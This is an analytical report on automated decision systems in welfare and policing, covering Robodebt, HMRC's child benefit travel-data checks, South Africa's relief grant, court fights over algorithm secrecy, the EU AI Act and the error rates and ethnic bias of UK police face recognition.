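The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required using a person's actual income each fortnight and that averaging income might not be consistent with it.

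The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Royal Commission on what happened to this advice. A February 2015 briefing to the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, stated that the scheme would need a change in the law. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently reversed.

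The Royal Commission found that by the start of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. An appeals tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the department continued. Benefit recipients had supplied information about themselves in order to be paid, and Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, used it in the media to discourage criticism. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power.

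The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into the scheme early that year and reported in April that it was operating consistently with the law. The department, which had paused the scheme for improvements, then resumed it. In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income that November, and in 2020 it decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaged income.

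The Ombudsman had relied on false information to reach that conclusion. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates corruption in the federal government, found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell of the Department of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct. It found that the other four people it investigated, including Morrison and the former head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. This is consistent with the Royal Commission's findings, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

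The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It concluded that there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts could not use the key admissions people made during its investigation. Such protections are right for anyone who might go to prison. A claim for overpaid benefits is less serious, but the department demanded money on evidence that would not have met even the lower standard for a creditor suing over an unpaid bill, who normally has to prove that someone owes the money.

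### What people paid and what they got back

According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, nearly nine in ten, who either paid or had the money taken from them.

Some of the 433,000 people did owe money. When the department later recalculated some of the debts without averaging, it found that certain people owed at least as much as it had already recovered from them. The court's figures measure how much the government claimed unlawfully but don't count these people, and the share of people who had received the right benefit remains unknown.

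Recipients began a class action in November 2019, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. SBS News reported that about 45% of those compensated received less than A$100. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had never seen, including evidence that officials may have known the scheme was unlawful. Two members of the class action used these documents to seek an appeal against the settlement. This led to a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026 and which provides up to A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal costs and administration.

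People can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Those who paid more than they owed can get A$1,750 without supplying evidence, because the government can identify them from its own data. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss. An individual assessment can pay much more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, but it requires evidence of the harm. If a Robodebt contributed to someone's death, relatives who developed a psychiatric illness as a result can also claim.

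One person objected that people in severe financial hardship had often been unable to see a doctor or keep records, and now had to prove what they had suffered. Justice Beach accepted that some proof was needed because the fund is limited and people's losses varied widely. Requiring proof is fair for large claims, but the registration requirement is harder to defend, since the first settlement didn't have one. By March 2026, about 116,000 people had registered for the second settlement. The administrator will return any money left over to the government.

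The settlement pays nothing to people who answered the department's letter with fortnightly figures and received a debt based on those figures. The court considered this reasonable because the debt was lawful. These people therefore get no compensation for the hours they spent finding old payslips, often to do a check that staff had once done.

Justice Beach was told to expect all the fixed payments by February 2027 and the rest by the end of July 2028. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* states that the first payments should go out before the end of 2026, and that the government will legislate so that the compensation doesn't reduce anyone's benefits.

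### British child benefit and airline records

In 2025 HMRC, the British tax authority, made a mistake similar to Robodebt's, and there is no evidence that it acted in bad faith. This suggests that Robodebt was not an isolated failure caused by one government's hunt for savings and a few dishonest officials.

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most people lose it if they move abroad, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying for years without knowing they have left. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains how HMRC tried to find these families by sending claimants' details to the Home Office, which looked for people who appeared to have flown out of Britain and stayed away for at least 12 weeks.

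Airlines supply these passenger records before departure, so they include people who never boarded. The Home Office advised HMRC not to rely on the records alone to decide where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore began by checking payroll records for signs that the parent was still working in Britain. Those staff weren't available when HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. It used temporary workers instead, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped.

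| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Restart, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | almost 4,100 by late July |
| Payroll check before contact? | Yes | No | Yes |
| When payment stopped | At once | At once | After a month to reply |
| Found ineligible | 61% | 39% | Almost half of about 650 closed cases |

In the rollout, HMRC suspended the payments and gave parents a month to prove that they lived in the country. It asked for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. Parents who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC's assessment before the rollout had described the extra work for eligible claimants as "small".

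Some matches had simple explanations. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family who missed their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. People in Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across the border, which left no record of their return. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 (90%) were eligible.

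HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told MPs that by late July 2026 it had confirmed about 14,400 claimants in the whole rollout as eligible and about 9,300 as ineligible, a false discovery rate of about 61%. The true rate could be higher, because not replying counted against people here too. In January, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that HMRC had found 1,109 people ineligible so far and had deemed another 5,600 to have left the country because they hadn't responded to letters or calls. Many of them probably had left, since people abroad are less likely to answer letters sent to a British address, but HMRC's final total doesn't distinguish those it has shown to have emigrated from those who never replied. The true rate could also be lower, because after the complaints began HMRC let people confirm by telephone, without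 documents, that they lived in Britain.

The missing payroll check explains only part of the harm. HMRC brought back a simplified version in the autumn and used it to restore 5,327 payments automatically. Even a well-run check would not have spared about 9,000 other eligible families, such as those in which the parent was self-employed or not working. They lost their money for a time because HMRC stopped paying before making inquiries.

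HMRC's defence is partly convincing. It estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, and it had compared the scheme with requiring every family to confirm regularly that it was still eligible. Confirmation would take 1.15 million hours if each of 6.9 million families spent ten minutes on it. The 14,400 wrongly suspended families would spend 144,000 hours in total if each needed ten hours to prove its case. Targeting can considerably reduce the total burden, even when most of the people it selects have done nothing wrong. But this doesn't justify stopping payments before people can respond, as HMRC has since shown by giving them a month to answer.

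HMRC also corrected itself far sooner than the Australian government. It changed the procedure within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, apologised, and backdated the payments. It had finished 93% of the enquiries into eligible families by the end of December, although it couldn't tell auditors how long the average family had waited for its money. A family with two children gets £44.95 a week at current rates, so eight weeks without payment would leave it about £360 short. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each.

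HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment by hand. This gave claimants little protection, since staff were instructed to suspend payment whenever there was a match. The checks are now part of HMRC's normal work, and it is considering looking further back in the travel records because it expects to save less than it first estimated. In the first rollout, it accidentally searched five years of records instead of one, which made errors more likely. Marks promised safeguards against repeating some of these errors. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announced a separate inquiry by MPs, who took written evidence until July.

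### South Africa's relief grant

British families had an existing payment that could be restored, but the South African government has used data matching to decide who can receive a payment in the first place.

The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020, during the Covid pandemic, for people with almost no income. It is now worth 370 rand a month, about US$23. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, reports that regulations from April 2022 allowed people to apply only online. The social security agency checked each applicant against government databases and their bank account, and in many cases treated the automated result as final.

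The bank check could count any deposit as income. A 500 rand loan from a cousin, or money from a neighbour to buy her groceries, could be treated as proof that an applicant didn't need the grant. In *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system*, May (2026) reported that the agency contracted commercial banks to carry out these checks, based on documents that the campaign group Open Secrets obtained.

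The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, when the government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new application process. The regulations changed several things at once, so the figures can't show how many people missed out because of a wrong database entry and how many because they had no phone, gave up or didn't qualify.

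The Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court. They argued that the databases had an error rate of 33% and that the agency rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These figures come from one side of the lawsuit. If the databases were wrong a third of the time, the high rejection rate probably doesn't mean that the first decisions were almost always right. An appeal that consulted the same records again would produce the same answer, even if the records were wrong. People could also appeal only online, which didn't help those who had already struggled with the website.

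In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and its income limit over time. The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026 the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to 139 billion rand a year (Damons 2026, *South Africa*). The present grant pays 370 rand a month to about 8 million people and costs around 36 billion rand a year.

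That is a serious objection to a more generous grant, but a weaker one to accurate checks. A government that can't afford to pay everyone in need can openly set a lower income limit, which Parliament and voters can then judge. If it instead saves the money by treating loans as wages, people who couldn't disprove the record lose out. The government also pointed to its kiosks and other help for people applying online. The judges questioned whether these were enough, and one asked about applicants who couldn't afford a cellphone.

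The Supreme Court of Appeal had not given its judgment by 25 November. That day, Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the government had put its plans for a permanent basic income on hold until the court rules. The government has extended the relief grant until March 2028.

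## Why those who run the systems disclose less

South African grant applicants had to explain deposits in their bank accounts, while a campaign group had to uncover documents to show that the government had hired commercial banks to check them. Operators usually defend such secrecy by saying that cheats would exploit published rules, that a supplier owns the software, or that openness would compromise investigations. Each argument justifies withholding some information, but operators often use these arguments to withhold much more.

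### What a cheat could do with the rules

Gaming a system means changing what it measures while continuing the conduct it is meant to detect. A man who takes his wages in cash to avoid a check of payroll records is gaming the system, but if he starts declaring his wages, he is obeying the rules. In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), the law professors Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe a contest in which people change their behaviour or the information they supply to get a better result, and operators respond by altering the system or hiding how it works.

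Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, also law professors, argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that disclosure leads to harmful gaming in fewer situations than operators claim. Much depends on how easily people can change a feature, and on whether they can do so without giving up the fraud. The answer varies a good deal between the features that a benefits office might use:

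| Feature | Can a cheat change it easily? | What a cheat gains if the office publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | No | No way to avoid a check |
| Nationality | No | No way to avoid a check |
| Receiving a disability benefit | Only by giving up the money | Almost nothing |
| Unsigned form | Yes, by signing it | Nothing, and the office gets a complete form |
| Reported rent | Yes, by entering another figure | The highest rent that attracts no attention |
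| Sudden rise in a bank balance | Yes, by keeping cash or using a friend's account | The largest deposit that attracts no attention |

Even the rent rule is worth hiding only if the office relies on the rent that claimants report. If it checks every figure with the landlord, a claimant who wants to cheat also needs a landlord who is willing to lie.

Suppose an office gives claimants four points for being under 30, two for foreign nationality, three for a rent above £900 and two for a tenancy that began in the past six months. It checks everyone with ten points or more. A 25-year-old foreign claimant with a new tenancy at £950 scores 11. If the office publishes the whole scheme, a cheat who has invented this tenancy can claim a rent of £899 instead and score 8. If it publishes only the cutoff and the points for age and nationality, the cheat doesn't know what to change. But a lawyer can still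 see that nationality can push someone over the cutoff, since a Briton with the same age, rent and tenancy would score 9 and avoid the check.

Publishing fixed characteristics carries some risk. A 50-year-old Briton can score at most 5 under this scheme, and a gang could infer even from the partial list that the office seldom checks such people, then recruit them to make false claims. The office could guard against this by also making random checks.

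An office has a better reason to withhold the running software than to withhold a list of its variables. Anyone with a working copy of a model can change one answer at a time and see how the score changes. Journalists did this with Rotterdam's model to test it for bias, but others could do it to find answers that lower the score. A list of variables doesn't allow this kind of testing.

Taxpayers, like welfare claimants, can face secret selection rules. American law lets the Internal Revenue Service withhold its standards for choosing tax returns to audit if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement, whatever the taxpayer's income. But an accountant who handles hundreds of returns can work out much of what attracts an audit. Most claimants know only their own case, so the same secrecy leaves them with less information.

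### SyRI

The Dutch government used the gaming argument to keep almost everything about the fraud detection system SyRI secret, even from parliament. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) linked the records of different public bodies to find people who might be breaking benefit, tax or labour rules. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) reconstructed the process from the legislative papers in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*.

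The tax authority, the police, prosecutors, benefit agencies and municipalities could take part. For each project, the participants and the social affairs ministry agreed on a risk model and sent their data to a foundation called the Information Bureau. The bureau replaced names with codes, combined the records and compared them with the model. It restored the names in the suspicious cases and sent those files to the ministry. The ministry looked for connections between the files and reported the people it considered worth investigating. The law allowed 17 categories of data, some of them very broad.

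The government published a few examples of what might raise suspicion: two people living together but registered at different addresses, a bank balance that rose sharply within a year, or ownership of several garages and vehicles. It kept the risk models, the algorithm and the ministry's method of finding connections secret. Yet cheats could easily act on the published examples by moving money or registering a car in someone else's name. If the government could reveal these examples, it could also have said whether its models used age or nationality.

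After civil rights groups, a trade union and others sued, The Hague District Court ruled in February 2020 that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was important and that using new technology for it made sense, but found the law "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to show that such a large intrusion was necessary and proportionate. The law also set too few limits on what data officials could combine. The court saw a risk that SyRI would make unintended links based on low income or migrant background, and noted that officials had used it only in poor neighbourhoods.

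In the SyRI case, the Dutch state told the judges no more about the system's secret components than it had told the public. Fear that people would game the system is a poor reason for that, because a judge can read a document without publishing it. The state lost because it chose not to produce evidence it had. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, the government treated recipients who couldn't find their old payslips as owing money.

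The judgment had limited reach. It came from a court of first instance and became final because the government didn't appeal. The judges ruled on only one law and didn't decide whether a SyRI risk report counted as an automated decision under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The public still doesn't know how SyRI scored people. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that other fraud detection systems could survive a similar challenge if the state explained them better. They add that the government probably lost little by giving up SyRI, which had apparently never found much fraud.

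SyRI also shows how operators can use the argument about confidential investigations to justify more secrecy than it supports. Someone who learns of an inquiry may warn an accomplice or empty an account, so investigators need to be able to act without notice. But the SyRI law never required officials to tell people, even afterwards, that they had processed their data or filed a risk report on them. Once an inquiry has ended without finding anything, there is usually little left to protect, except perhaps the name of an informant. Confidentiality is an even weaker reason for withholding totals, because a department can publish how many people it flagged last year, and how many of them had done nothing wrong, without alerting anyone under investigation.

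### Explanations and trade secrets

Private companies rely more on trade secrets. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating firm, had automatically assessed the customer's credit as too weak. A court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce the ruling didn't know what the firm should disclose, so it asked the EU's highest court.

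The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a firm using automated credit assessment must describe the procedure it actually used, so that the customer can understand which personal data went into the decision and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The firm might, for example, say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If the firm believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically put trade secrets ahead of the customer's right to an explanation.

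This is a sensible way to deal with a supplier's claim of secrecy, because a neutral body examines the supposed secret instead of taking the firm's word for it. It would also suit public agencies that buy their software. An agency could avoid much of the problem by refusing to buy a system if the supplier won't let the agency explain decisions.

The ruling is less helpful to someone whom a fraud model has selected for a check. Telling a customer that they would have got the contract with one fewer missed bill mostly encourages people to pay their bills, but telling a claimant that they would have avoided a check if their rent were £50 lower reveals the threshold. The GDPR also allows governments to restrict this right by law to protect tax collection, social security or criminal investigations.

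Agencies can also argue that the right covers only automated decisions and that an official reviews each of their cases. The Court of Justice limited that argument in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A claimant could use the same reasoning against a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow the score.

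### The source code of BOSCO

In Spain the dispute was over the source code of BOSCO, a government application that checks whether low-income households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. When someone applies, the electricity company enters their details in BOSCO, which returns a green or red flag, normally without a reason. The company has to follow the result.

Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public bodies, asked for BOSCO's code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts agreed with the council. In *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio reports showing in 2019 that errors in BOSCO were keeping eligible people from getting help. In court, it pointed to widows whom BOSCO had wrongly rejected and to a form of consent that BOSCO required from large families although the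 rules did not.

The government argued that the code was its intellectual property, and that attackers could use it to find weaknesses and reach databases showing who was disabled or had suffered domestic violence. An official also warned that attackers might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court rejected these arguments and ordered the government to give Civio the code. In *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), the court accepted that the security risk was real but noted that every program carries such a risk, so if that were enough to justify refusal, nobody could obtain public source code. The code contained no personal data about applicants, and outside scrutiny could also help the government find and repair weaknesses. The court gave the intellectual property claim little weight because the state had created BOSCO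 to carry out a public duty, not to compete in a market.

The EU court had said that seeing an algorithm doesn't explain a decision to the person affected. The Spanish court said that a general explanation of BOSCO didn't let the public check whether the software followed the law. Both are right, because a rejected widow needs to know which condition she failed according to BOSCO, and a programmer needs the code to find out whether it rejects every widow in her position.

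The judges held that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, after weighing the interests in each case. Civio (2025) goes further, saying that the judgment now applies to any algorithm that public bodies use in ways that affect citizens. The judges also suggested that the government could attach conditions, such as a duty of confidentiality, so Civio's right to see the code may not include a right to publish it. They gave weight to the fact that no independent authority in Spain supervises such programs.

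BOSCO was also an easy case because it applies eligibility rules that anyone can read in the law, so its code should contain no secret criteria for a cheat to exploit. The government mentioned the need to protect inspections, but the Supreme Court dismissed this because nobody had explained how it applied. A fraud department that could show how people would evade specific rules would have a better chance of keeping those rules secret.

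Civio took seven years to win its case, whereas Britain's DWP gives the claimants it reviews two weeks to produce their bank statements. According to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), Civio was preparing new requests based on the judgment in August 2026, some of them about algorithms in social security and the public employment service.

### The French scoring model

In France, the dispute over secrecy concerns a model that the family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), uses to choose which recipients to check. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, reports that the model analyses data on more than 32 million people each month and produces more than 13 million scores. A low income, unemployment, and receiving the minimum income or disability benefits all raise a person's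 score.

Nobody would turn down a disability benefit to lower their score, so the risk of gaming is a weak reason to hide that receiving one raises it. CNAF could reply that people with changing incomes and complicated benefits make more mistakes, and that a check can also find money they are owed. But that is an argument for using these features, and CNAF could make it just as well in public.

In October 2024, 15 organisations challenged the model on data protection and discrimination grounds before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Ten more joined in January 2026. The Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, had sent the court an opinion supporting the discrimination complaint. The claimants also obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025, which they say acknowledges discriminatory effects.

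CNAF published the code of its new model on 15 January 2026, soon after bringing it into use. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net, CNAF filed a brief that still defended the secrecy of the current code. La Quadrature then asked for the previous version, which dated from 2018 and was in use when the lawsuit began. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court in February that CNAF hadn't replied.

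People scored before 2026 would need the old model to show how it treated them. Secrecy is also harder to justify for the old model than for the new one, because nobody can cheat a model that has stopped scoring people. CNAF could object that the new model resembles the old one, but it has already published the new one.

CNAF presents the new model as part of a wider change. It has set up an ethics committee that includes benefit users' associations and outside experts, and adopted a charter for its algorithms. In notes of a working group meeting, published by Cnaf (2025), participants discuss the high risk of lawsuits over such models across Europe and conclude that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid. The risk of lawsuits gives any operator a motive for secrecy unrelated to cheats, although here it may also have encouraged CNAF to publish.

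Publishing the code could provide some evidence on whether disclosure helps people game the system. CNAF reported detecting €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. If disclosure does help them, CNAF should detect less fraud in later years. The comparison will be imperfect because CNAF changed the model at the same time and is introducing a system that takes more income information directly from employers and other agencies.

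In January 2026 the claimants expected a public hearing that spring. They wanted the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, whose answer would bind courts in every member state.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Civio and the French groups had to ask for information and then sue. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to provide some of it without being asked. It classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

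An authority that uses such a system must register it in a public EU database. Before first using the system, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The assessment covers whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and how people can complain. The authority sends the results to a regulator and includes a summary in the database entry. It must also tell people that it is using the system to make or help make decisions about them. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

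These duties leave gaps in welfare monitoring. An agency could argue that a model doesn't assess eligibility or reduce benefits if it only selects people for checks. The obvious reply is that the agency runs the checks to decide whether to reduce or reclaim benefits, but courts may have to settle the point. The right to an explanation also requires a harmful decision, so a mother who spends weeks answering questions and then keeps her benefit might not qualify, although she has borne most of the burden of a false flag.

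The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so BOSCO and Robodebt's income averaging would probably fall outside it, even though a simple rule can wrongly reject or bill thousands of people. The GDPR has no such exclusion, which makes the Dun & Bradstreet ruling more useful against simple programs.

Police, migration, asylum and border authorities must register their high-risk systems too, but in a part of the database that the public can't see. These entries omit the summaries of the impact assessments. Regulators can read the entries, so the systems still get some outside scrutiny. There are good reasons to hide some details of police work, but the exception covers whole fields of government, whether or not a particular disclosure would do any harm. An asylum seeker can't look up whether an authority uses AI to assess claims like theirs, while a benefit claimant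 should eventually be able to.

The rules for these systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it the first substantive amendment to the Act. Public authorities may have longer for systems they already use, because the original Act gave them until August 2030 to bring those into line.

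### Public registers

The Netherlands and Britain already publish descriptions of government algorithms. The Dutch Algorithm Register, which opened in December 2022, accepts entries from ministries, municipalities, water boards and other public bodies, but they had no general legal duty to take part when it began. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers fewer bodies, but in 2024 the government made it mandatory for central departments, and then for agencies that deal directly with the public. Local councils can use it voluntarily.

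The requirement produced few entries at first. The Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 records by January. Both countries also let public bodies withhold information that could undermine enforcement, so fraud models are among the systems most likely to have a vague entry or none.

A Dutch entry typically describes the algorithm's purpose, legal basis and data, and the role of staff in decisions. A British record gives a short summary and a contact address, then more detail on the data, the risks and how the tool influences decisions. Either would help a welfare adviser learn that a model exists and what kinds of information it uses. But the operator writes the entry, and a reader has no easy way to check it. Rotterdam's entry, for example, was wrong about its model's use of age.

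Even an accurate register entry describes a system in general, without revealing whom it has flagged. The adviser in Blackpool wanted to know whether DWP had picked the client at random or because something looked wrong, which no register would show. DWP could have explained this by adding one sentence to its message, and telling a client "we chose your claim at random" does not help anyone commit fraud.

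## Police face recognition and predictive policing

DWP writes to the claimants it reviews, but people whose pictures come up in a police face-recognition search usually hear nothing unless an officer decides to question them. They have no forms to fill in, so nearly all of the burden on an honest person comes from false flags, which can lead to an arrest.

### How a face search works

British police use face recognition in three ways. In a *retrospective* search they try to identify someone from an existing picture, such as a CCTV frame. *Live* recognition compares people walking past a camera with a *watchlist* of people the police are looking for. In an *officer-initiated* search, an officer photographs someone with a phone to find out who they are. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes how police handle the results of retrospective searches, and the whole process runs roughly as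 follows:

1. **Image.** An officer submits a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image.
2. **Template.** The software finds the face and converts it into a list of numbers, called a template.
3. **Comparison.** It compares this template with the template of every picture in the database and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. **Threshold.** Pictures that score above a set threshold become possible matches. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches but misses more right ones.
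5. **Human check.** A trained operator looks at the possible matches. If the operator confirms one, an investigating officer reviews it and should look for other evidence before acting.

An innocent person's risk depends on where police use cameras, whose pictures they search, and how often the software confuses that person with someone else. A better algorithm reduces only the last of these.

### Where the cameras are and whose pictures police hold

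As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live face recognition, according to POST, the British parliament's science and technology office. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. The Metropolitan Police has also fixed cameras to lampposts in Croydon, south London. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* quotes the force's announcement that it would use live recognition at a protest for the first time. Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, calculated that more than half of the 2024 deployments in London were in areas with an above-average share of Black residents. Police say they choose locations based on crime.

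Live cameras seldom misidentify the faces they scan. Computer Weekly reported a 2023 test in which the software used in London and South Wales wrongly matched about one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. Essex Police paused its cameras because of an earlier study, but a second test of the software in Essex then found no significant bias at three settings, according to the force's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). But people who live near a permanent camera may pass it hundreds of times a year, and someone who looks like a wanted person could trigger it repeatedly. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, had to spend 30 minutes proving his identity after live cameras misidentified him.

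When officers use face recognition on their phones, they choose whom to scan. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises figures that the Guardian published on 257 adults and 14 children scanned in 2025. Ethnic minority people were 24% of those scanned, 11% of those arrested and about 7% of the population. The gap is smaller when scans are compared with arrests instead of population, but it remains. If officers made most of the scans in Cardiff, which is more diverse than the rest of the area, that could explain some of the remaining gap. The force said the figures raised concerns and that it was reviewing its approach.

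Retrospective searches use about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that many of the people pictured had never been charged with a crime. Someone arrested once and released can therefore appear in searches years later, while someone never arrested can't, even if they closely resemble a suspect. Black people make up 4% of the population of England and Wales but nearly 10% of arrests among white, Asian and Black people, so they are over-represented before the software makes any mistakes. Some American police forces search driving licence photographs instead, which spreads the risk more evenly by exposing nearly every adult to it.

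### The test of the police database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's search algorithm, made by Cognitec, for the Home Office. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody pictures. When the volunteer was in the test database, the best match was the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then removed the volunteers' own pictures and searched for them again, so that anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The table shows how often the software returned someone in these searches.

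| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women only | Right person found, if in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 99.8% |

These are false positive rates per search, grouped by the ethnicity of the person in the probe image. The burden of a mistake falls on a different person, the one the software wrongly returns from the database, who usually belongs to the same ethnic group.

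Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 is much worse for Black subjects, because their rate rises from 5.5% to 51%. But their rate also falls from more than 100 times the rate for white subjects to only about four times, so judging the settings by this ratio alone would lead to the wrong choice. The 100-fold figure is also imprecise, because the margin of error on the white rate is as large as the rate itself.

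The test used similar numbers of men and women, but most people police arrest are men. Suppose that police make 10,000 searches for people who aren't in the database, roughly in proportion to arrests: 7,000 white men, 1,300 white women, 700 Asian men, 100 Asian women, 800 Black men and 100 Black women. Multiplying each number by the laboratory's rate for that group gives the number of searches that return a wrong person. For Black women at 0.70, for example, that is 100 × 71.6%, or about 72.

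| Person in the probe image | Searches | Wrong matches at 0.80 | Wrong matches at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8,300 | 1 | 782 |
| Asian | 800 | 40 | 318 |
| Black | 900 | 13 | 286 |
| Total | 10,000 | 54 | 1,386 |

At 0.70, more than half of the wrong matches come from searches for white people, because police make so many of those searches. But a search for a Black person is more than three times as likely to return a wrong match as a search for a white person, and a search for an Asian person is more than four times as likely. The lower threshold would return about 1,330 more wrong matches in the first 10,000 searches, which are for people who are not in the database. In another 10,000 searches, for people who are in the database, it would find the right person about 80 more times.

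### How police chose the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. According to internal documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council restored the old threshold a month later. The police lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the council had done so to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

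The higher threshold probably did miss some real offenders. In the laboratory, the software found more than nine in ten of the people it should have found even at 0.90, but the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed. Police may have only a blurred face from a CCTV camera, and the right person's picture may then get a low score. The higher threshold must also have removed many wrong matches, and without a count of both, nobody can tell whether returning to the lower one was worthwhile.

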